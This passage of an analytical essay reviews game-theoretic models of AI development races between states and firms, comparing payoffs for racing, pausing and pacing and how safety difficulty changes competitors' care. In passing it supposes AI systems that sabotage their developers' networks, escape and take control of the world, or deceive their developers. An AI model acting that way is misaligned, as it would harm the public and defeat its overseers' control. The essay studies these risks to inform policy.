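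Tan's argument is therefore strongest in the last days of a race, when a state believes that its rival is about to deploy and that a short delay won't make anything safer. He makes much the same point about monitoring, writing that a leader confident that the rival was far from deploying would go back to weighing the full risk.

### If the risk depends on who deploys

The cancellation also requires the chance of disaster to be the same whichever state deploys. A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it thinks its own system is more dangerous, it has a reason to let the rival go ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and its system is then safe. They found that a state therefore pauses even against a racer when the damage it fears is above a certain level.

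The disaster may also fall mainly on the state that caused it. Grace compares AI developers to cities each pulling a wooden horse through their gates, without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy soldiers. In her comparison, knowing that other cities are doing the same is not enough reason to join them, because a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it. Tan's players don't have this protection, since soldiers from either horse would sack both cities.

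Real failures could be of either kind. A system that sabotaged its developer's own networks would mostly harm the state that built it, while one that escaped and took control of the world would harm other states too. In Tan's model, with the numbers used above, a shared loss of 900 doesn't stop a state from deploying ahead of its rival, but an additional loss of 35 that would fall only on the deploying state does.

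Tan therefore proposes two remedies. The first is to make the deploying state deposit a large sum, which it loses if it deploys a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the disaster to make states as cautious as a planner who cared equally about both, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need about 49 percent, so the states would have to agree to an almost equal split before either knew who would win.

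### If a second racer adds to the danger

In both Tan's model and Papenhausen's, only one system can cause the disaster. This assumption is reasonable if the first superintelligence would prevent any other from emerging. But two states might deploy within weeks of each other, or each might lose control of a system before either had won. In either case, a player that joins the race makes a disaster more likely.

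Suppose that each racer's system causes a disaster with probability q, independently of the other, and that either disaster ruins both players. If q is 20 percent and both race, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 percent. The expected payoff from a mutual race is

(1 − q)²(W + L)/2 + (1 − (1 − q)²)D.

Consider a player whose rival is certain to race. The rival's system may cause a disaster whatever this player does, so that possibility cancels, as it does in Tan's model. What remains is the case in which the rival's system turns out to be safe. In that case a player that paused gets L, while a player that raced gets (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD, because its own system might still fail. Racing is the better reply only if q is below

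(W − L) / (W + L + 2|D|).

The threshold for keeping to a mutual pause doesn't change, because only one system is involved when a single player breaks it. With W at 10 and D at −90, it is still 10 percent. The threshold for pausing against a racer depends on how bad it is to lose. It is about 7.5 percent if L is −4, and about 33 percent if L is −40. Mutual pause is worth 0 in every row of this table:

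| Payoff from losing (L) | Perceived risk (q) | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5% | 5 | −6.1 | −8.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −4 | 9% | 1 | −13.0 | −11.7 | Chicken |
| −4 | 20% | −10 | −30.5 | −21.2 | Harmony |
| −40 | 5% | 5 | −22.3 | −42.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −40 | 20% | −10 | −42 | −50 | Assurance game |
| −40 | 40% | −30 | −63 | −60 | Harmony |

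When losing the race lowers a player's payoff by only 4, the game is chicken if the risk of catastrophe is between about 7.5 and 10 percent. Fear of catastrophe then restrains one of the players, and each has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop racing. Above 10 percent the game is harmony, and neither player needs to trust the other.

When the payoff from losing, L, is −40, the game is never chicken. If the risk of catastrophe is between 10 and about 33 percent, it is an assurance game instead. The switch from chicken to assurance happens when L is about −8.2. Papenhausen is still right that the fear of losing doesn't affect the catastrophe threshold, but it strongly affects what a player does when its rival is already racing.

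In the extreme case, a player thinks losing is as bad as the disaster itself (L = D). The threshold for pausing against a racer is then 100 percent, whatever the value of W, so the player will never hold back while its rival races, however much danger its own system adds.

Assuming that the two risks are independent probably overstates the case for restraint. Rivals use similar methods, so if one side's system is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too. The formula still works if q is replaced by the added risk, meaning the chance that the second system fails when the first one doesn't. A player might put the danger from its rival's system at 20 percent and the added risk from its own at 5 percent. With L at −4, it should race, because 5 percent is below the threshold of 7.5 percent. If it put the added risk at 10 percent, it should pause. An estimate of the overall probability of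 doom therefore doesn't settle how someone should respond to a rival who is racing.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known argument that losing would be intolerable. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates what a technological lead can do with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

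Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, that a few months might be enough during very rapid progress, and that the leader could even destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He adds that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would never rebel. On this view, L is enormously negative for the United States and its allies, and the loss might never end.

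He expects extreme risks while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and thinks the leader may need to stop for six months at a critical moment or give much of its computing power to alignment research. He fears a close race most of all, because a country with a two-month lead, unlike one with a two-year lead, would have no time to spare for safety. He therefore advises getting far enough ahead to have time for caution.

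This advice depends on the United States gaining a large lead and then being willing to give up some of it for safety, and one could easily happen without the other. If the United States races and its lead stays small, it ends up in the situation Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

### Opponents who agree that losing would be terrible

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise of a decisive military advantage for the sake of argument and assume that states care most about survival. They disagree with him mostly about how much a state would gain by trying to win.

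They describe three dangers that a state would have to get past. The first is war, because a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system is finished. A rival that thought it could win might not attack, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to be careful. The second is loss of control, because a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in capability, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. The third is that, even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

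If those dangers are large, W is small or even negative, and a state has little to gain by breaking a mutual pause. But this does little to restrain a state whose rival is already racing. Katzke and Futerman treat extinction and being at an adversary's mercy as equally bad, since a state that cares only about its own survival loses everything either way. In the model with independent risks, a player who considers the two outcomes equally bad never pauses against a racer.

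In their example of the same problem, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system. It would hold back only if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

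The example depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose that the Chinese system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that the United States gains only its own security by winning. Building is then better only if Chinese dominance is at least 44 percent as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, would have considered dominance less bad than that. Discussing the possibility that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

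Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about how much trust an agreement would need. They illustrate the assurance game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so. But they make being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, which doesn't fit the premise that being left behind is as bad as extinction. In the independent-risk model with L and D both at −90 and q at 20 percent, a state would need to be 76 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Verification could still be imperfect, but it would have to be much better than their illustration suggests.

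### Opponents who doubt that losing would be so bad

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the military premise in *Against racing to AGI*. An advanced AI might be enough to defeat a country with only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over one that was slightly behind. A laggard could also catch up by stealing the leader's model, or slow the leader down by sabotage. If so, both the benefit of winning the race and the harm from losing it are smaller.

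They present their case as a series of changes to a prisoner's dilemma, using numbers that are meant to show only the order of the outcomes:

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

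The final row is an assurance game, but in every row a state whose rival is racing does better to race too. Racing gives it 2 in the first row and 1 in the others. Holding back alone gives it 0 throughout, even though doubts about dominance are also a reason to raise that payoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a note that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's dominance, but leave this out of their numbers.

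They decline to say whether a state should race if its rival will race no matter what. They think the question is unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to. This is a fair answer to someone who treats the rival's choice as fixed, but it is less useful to a government that has held back and sees its rival speeding up anyway. For that situation, they suggest deterrence, including the threat of sabotage, and offers of cooperation.

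In a 2023 article in Time, Katja Grace pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune. A company can have a very negative L while the public's is close to zero, so if the company's leaders describe the situation as an arms race, they are describing their own payoffs. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but a person who sprints may break the ice for all of them. If one person sprints, that doesn't make it sensible for a second to do the same, because each sprinter puts more strain on the ice.

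*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes two responses to the fear that somebody will build a machine that seizes control of the world. One is to build a similar but harmless machine first. The other is to try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. Tan's comparison between leading and following includes only the first.

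### Will the rival race anyway?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Aschenbrenner. They agree that permanent totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear, but point out that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. They doubt that China would wait peacefully while the United States pulled ahead. They also doubt that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. Their evidence for this is limited to the current Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

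Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge the strength of the fear of losing. They quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Someone who means that slogan literally ranks L below D, and will not pause while a rival races, however great they think the danger is.

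Few of the writers on either side seem to hold that view, and they disagree less about the danger of AI than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner and his critics all think a close race would be extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman even accept, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's account of what losing would mean. The two sides disagree more about whether an agreement could hold, whether the winner would use its lead to be careful, and whether China will race whatever the United States does.

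Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This is evidence against the claim that an all-out race is already under way. It is weaker evidence against Situational Awareness, because Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort only once its leaders understood what was at stake.

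If he is right about that, American policy could still affect when the effort begins. An American programme whose declared purpose is decisive military superiority would be likely to convince China's leaders that they need one too. The United States would then face a rival that was racing, and its own reasons for racing would look stronger than they did at the start.

Even a state that won't slow down has a reason to help its rival avoid a disaster that would ruin both. Rendall and colleagues give the precedent of the United States telling the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example with L at −4, a player whose rival races alone has an expected payoff of −21.2 when the risk is 20 percent and −12.6 when it is 10 percent. Sharing a safety method that cut the rival's risk from 20 to 10 percent would therefore be worth 8.6 to that player, provided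 the method didn't also help the rival go faster.

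## Do competitors take more care when safety looks harder?

So far the players have mostly had two options, racing and pausing. Developers in a real race also decide how much care to take, including how long to test a system, how many researchers to assign to safety, and whether to delay a release to fix a fault. Harder alignment makes rushing more dangerous but also makes safety work take more time and resources, so developers might do more of it or less, and the models give different results.

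### What safety costs in speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of how careful the losing teams were.

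A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much capability matters relative to that penalty. If μ is 4, a very capable team can be completely safe and still beat a weak team that takes no precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats a completely safe one, whatever their capabilities. Hard alignment would therefore correspond to a low μ in this model. As a fraction of the capability range, the safety tax is 1/μ.

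Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

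If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams choose less safety. The overall risk is 1 − μn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because at that level the runner-up cannot gain by reducing its own safety to overtake it. The risk is then 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) when μ is below e.

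For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas (and the ones that replace them at higher μ) give these risks of disaster:

| μ | Cost of full safety, as a share of the capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 200% | 75% | 83% | 83% |

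Whatever the teams know about capabilities, the risk rises when each unit of safety requires giving up more speed. It rises because the same sacrifice produces less safety, not because teams sacrifice less. When nobody knows any team's capability, each team gives up speed worth half the capability range whether μ is 2, 1 or 0.5. An outsider who judged a developer by how much speed it gave up for safety would see no change.

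Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two and μ at 1, the risk is 80 percent if nobody knows any capability and 83 percent if teams know only their own or everyone's. Lower enmity reduces the risk. With two teams, μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5, it falls to 0 percent if nobody knows any capability, 56 percent if teams know only their own and 42 percent if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when nobody knows any capability. Whether it's safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on their enmity and on μ.

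### Decisive races, and what rivals know

In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead allows for luck. A state whose score is d points higher than its rival's wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a lead matters. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula, with 1/σ in place of m. If two equally capable states are both fully safe and one drops all its precautions, it gains a one-point lead. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 percent if m is 1, and to 99.8 percent if m is 6.

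A more decisive race is usually more dangerous because competitors gain more by cutting corners. For two states that know they are equally capable, the equations give a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race. If e is 1, both states are fully safe when m is 2 or less, but their safety falls to 50 percent when m is 4 and 20 percent when m is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see rising decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon. The United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. The war would also explain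 much of this. But the argument applies to any race in which people come to believe that a little more speed will settle the outcome, even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress in AI could therefore raise the risk.

When capabilities are revealed, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. In the main example (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9), keeping capabilities private is more dangerous than making them public when m is below about 6, and less dangerous when m is above that. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, because cutting corners on safety no longer decides the contest. States that can only guess at each other's strength adjust more slowly.

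The early Cold War illustrates both effects. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Accurate public figures might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the Soviet space programme was at least level with the American one, and it made the Americans hurry. The same rivals were reacting to both events at once, so the examples can't show how much the information itself mattered.

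Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can do damage. The danger then depends on a weighted average of the two states' safety. If the two are weighted equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows either one's capability, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's system were dangerous, because its precautions now affect only half the danger. The added danger from a second racer can be a reason to stay out of a race, as in the independent-risk model, but a state already racing may take fewer precautions when the danger is shared.

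### When a laggard gambles

Competitors can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that pass through three levels of knowledge about a new military technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better (if it has one), or hold off. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1.

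In a simplified case, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 19 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. When enmity (e) is 0.6, deploying is worth −0.53 and waiting −0.6, so the laggard deploys. When e is 0.3, deploying is worth −0.32 and waiting −0.3, so it waits. It would also wait when e is 0.6 if its chance of winning were only 5 percent.

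The dangerous laggard is therefore both hostile and fairly capable. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. A weak or less hostile laggard waits while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up. This qualifies the view, shared by Aschenbrenner and his critics, that a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some laboratory support for the idea that position matters. In its game, players' unsafe choices followed their competitive position more than the level of risk or their attitude to it.

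In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a leader and a laggard can sometimes keep to a pact without outside enforcement. Under such a pact, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues found that it can even make a technology race more dangerous.

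In one example, one state is ahead, e is 0.3 and deploying a weaker, better-understood version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to abandon caution and deploy their most powerful versions. The overall risk is lowest when the powerful version is either very safe or very dangerous. These results describe the least risky equilibrium, so rivals who coordinate badly could face a higher risk.

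The effect is weaker between bitter enemies. They may already be deploying their most dangerous systems, and if so, making those systems safer helps. For other rivals, Stafford and colleagues suggest it may be better to share safety research only once it has made a large difference, or to work on the safety of less powerful versions that states could use instead.

In the earlier example, where winning is worth 10, losing −4 and disaster −90, a player gained by sharing a safety method with a rival that was already racing. But suppose the rival is pausing because it thinks the risk is 20 percent, and the shared method cuts the risk to 9 percent, below the catastrophe threshold. The rival now gains by racing. If it does, the expected value for a player that keeps pausing falls from 0 to −11.7.

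*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives an example in which players take more care when the technology is more dangerous, but only enough to cancel the extra danger. Each player decides how much restraint to impose on its technology. Less restraint makes the technology stronger in the contest between them, but a catastrophe ruins everyone if the least restrained player crosses a limit that nobody knows in advance. The probability of catastrophe is γx, where γ is how dangerous the technology is and x is that player's level of recklessness. If γ doubles, the players halve x, and the probability of catastrophe stays the same.

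In that example, the rivalry alone determines the risk. Suppose there are two players, and the gain from winning rather than losing is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then about 7 percent in a moderately decisive contest and 42 percent in a very decisive one. Keeping the risk even that low depends on the players coordinating. Maximum recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, because a player gains no protection by being more careful than the most reckless one.

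### Where safe conduct spreads

Whereas the players in these models calculate their best choice, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who do well. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe, then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones, but one that is always unsafe has a probability p of losing all its gains in a disaster.

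In a near race, the final prize is much larger than the income earned along the way. Two safe developers share the prize, and so do two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair earns it v times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Everyone is better off if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/v. However, an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe conduct tends to spread only when

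p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, developers copy each other's unsafe conduct and all end up worse off, so regulation would help. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues think enforcing safety would do harm by delaying the benefits.

News that safety is harder can raise both p and v. Suppose p is 80 percent and v is 1.5, so safe conduct is spreading. Developers then learn that careless systems are slightly more dangerous than they thought, which raises p to 85 percent, and that careful work takes much longer, which raises v to 3. The threshold rises to 89 percent, which is now above p, so unsafe conduct takes over even though the danger has grown.

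The thresholds are this high partly because a developer that causes a disaster loses only its winnings. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when rivals share the setback, but the model still leaves out losses much larger than the prize. Such losses produced a threshold of 10 percent in Papenhausen's model. The model also assumes that developers copy successful ones, which describes an industry with frequent setbacks better than one facing a single catastrophe that would leave nobody to learn from it.

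When the final prize is far off, income along the way matters more, and developers who are caught being unsafe lose some of it. With p at 60 percent, unsafe conduct dominates when the prize is near, while safe and conditionally safe conduct dominate when it is distant. In some distant races, safe conduct spreads even though developers would gain more by taking risks. Believing that powerful AI is close can therefore make developers less careful, even if their view of its danger stays the same.

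### More competitors, or richer ones

Polborn finds that a race between two competitors is the most dangerous, as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. With more rivals, being slightly more reckless is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

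They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, for the same reason that states do in Tan's suicide region.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the risk of disaster if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but increases that risk if there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its rivals to slow down, according to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work.

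### Danger and delay

Most of these models vary only one kind of difficulty at a time. Armstrong and colleagues use the parameter μ to vary how much precautions slow a team down, but they assume that a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues vary how dangerous the technology is, as does Polborn.

Two additions to Emery-Xu and colleagues' model make it possible to compare them. Let r be the chance of disaster if a state takes no care, and t the number of points that full safety costs. (Both are 1 in the original.) For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the chance that the winner's system is safe is then

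2r / (mte),

though it can't be lower than 1 − r or higher than 1. With winning at 10, losing at −4 and disaster at −90, losing costs 14 of the 100 points between winning and disaster, so e is 0.14. If m is 10, the risk of disaster is as follows:

| Risk if nobody takes care (r) | Full safety costs 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
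| 80% | 0% | 43% | 71% |

If full safety means giving up 1 point, the states take no care when r is 30 percent, some when it is 50 percent, and every precaution when it is 80 percent. Greater danger makes them more careful because each precaution prevents more harm but slows them no more than before. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms can go on racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high.

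States take less care, however, when safety requires them to give up more points. When the danger, r, is 80 percent, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 71 percent if safety requires 4 points instead of 1. If r rises from 30 to 80 percent while the points required rise from 1 to 4, the risk more than doubles.

The prospect of a worse disaster, on the other hand, makes states more careful, however hard safety is to achieve. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in their model, making a disaster more harmful never lowers expected safety. In the worst case in the table, doubling the loss from disaster to −180 would cut the risk from 71 to 46 percent.

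Whether competitors take more care depends on how much they must slow down to reduce risk by a given amount. If researchers showed that AI systems deceive their developers and also found a way to prevent it with little delay, rivals should become more careful. If researchers instead discovered that the only known remedy failed and that a replacement would take three years, rivals might become more frightened but less careful.

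## What changes when rivals can watch each other and slow down along the way?

In most of the models so far, rivals make one choice and can't change it later. Real developers can speed up, slow down or stop as they go, and they learn something about what the others are doing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, asks developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that the work of preventing harm can keep up. This approach, called pacing, differs from a pause because development continues, and Amodei expects progress to seem fast even then.

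Other company leaders soon voiced support, but a company that slows down still has to worry that its rivals won't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### Capability and safety as two moving lines

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. Safety, meaning the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, with a probability per unit of time, called the hazard, that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

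A firm is racing when it develops at speed 1. Two firms are pacing when both are on the safety line and advance with it at speed g.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of a race from the safety line by as much as the actual, possibly rising, hazard does. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

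- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances no longer is.

In these equilibria, a firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety line, and whatever those positions are, neither firm could gain by changing its plan.

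At each cutoff, the hazard equals the growth lost by slowing down. The lower cutoff comes from comparing what happens when both firms race with what happens when both pace. Profits grow at rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and the firms prefer it if the hazard is smaller than that. The upper cutoff comes from a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. If the leader slows from 1 to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth but stays on the safety line and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. It gains by slowing down if the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α.

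In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate r is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years and the cutoffs are hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. In a disaster, these firms lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society could sustain pacing more easily.

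### What watching does to the game

Suppose first that neither firm can ever see what the other is doing. Each chooses once between pacing and racing, starting level with its rival and with safety. With a constant hazard, these are a firm's payoffs in the example, as multiples of its initial rate of profit:

| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | Game if neither can see the other | Equilibria if each sees the other at once |
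|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Assurance game | Pacing |

In the middle row, a firm that breaks away gets 0.42 only if its rival keeps pacing. If the rival notices and responds at once, both end up racing and the firm gets 0.34, less than the 0.40 it had before breaking away. Watching therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Immediate detection has the same effect in Aarne and Petrie's treaty model.

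Of the three regions, the middle one fits the assurance game well, but the lower and upper ones do not fit the prisoner's dilemma and harmony well. Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer the joint race to joint pacing, so they are in deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This outcome suits both firms, but it exposes everyone else to a danger that the firms do not take into account.

The top region falls just short of harmony. If a rival really did race forever, a firm level with it would still do better to race (0.29) than to pace (0.22), because the rival's system would be dangerous anyway. But permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm that got slightly ahead would want to slow down and so would not carry out a plan to race in every situation. Suppose a leader is on the safety line with a lead of 0.1, its rival always races, and the effective hazard is 1.1. Racing on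 is worth 0.3226 to the leader, while pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3274.

At an effective hazard of 0.9, the same leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again. So it slows down only if it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up. Expecting the rival to slow down can be self-fulfilling, and so can expecting it to race, just as in the one-shot assurance game.

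Firms can also cooperate without being safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient firms in the middle region can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one developing at full speed while the other waits. Both keep to the arrangement because breaking it would set off a permanent race. But the firm whose turn it is moves ahead of the safety line, so both firms face a risk of disaster in exchange for higher expected profits.

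### Faster safety research, and a late start

Faster safety progress favours pacing mainly because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1.0 to 0.2. Faster progress also makes racing less dangerous, since safety falls behind more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the reduction in lost growth matters more. But if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

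Patience helps when the hazard rises during a race, because the worst danger then comes late and a patient firm gives it more weight. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

Harder alignment can both raise the hazard and lower g. Suppose researchers learn that the hazard is 0.7 instead of 0.6, and that safety will advance at g = 0.25 instead of 0.5. Pacing was possible before, because the hazard of 0.6 was above the lower cutoff of 0.5. Now the hazard of 0.7 is below the new lower cutoff of 0.75, so the firms race even though they think the technology is more dangerous. Rivals in the previous section likewise took less care when safety slowed them down more.

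The firms in this model can't change g. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In the model, too, the risk depends on how fast the firms go, but the model leaves out any safety research they might do. If a slowdown freed people and computing power for that research, pacing would be more attractive than the cutoffs indicate.

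Firms that would have paced from the safety line may refuse to pause once they are well past it. A pause doesn't remove the danger from systems already beyond the line, so the firms remain exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms in the example pause if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units, or 3.7 years if a unit is 30 years, and race forever if it is longer. At a hazard of 1.5, they are willing to wait up to 6.9 years.

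### Progress that rivals can't see

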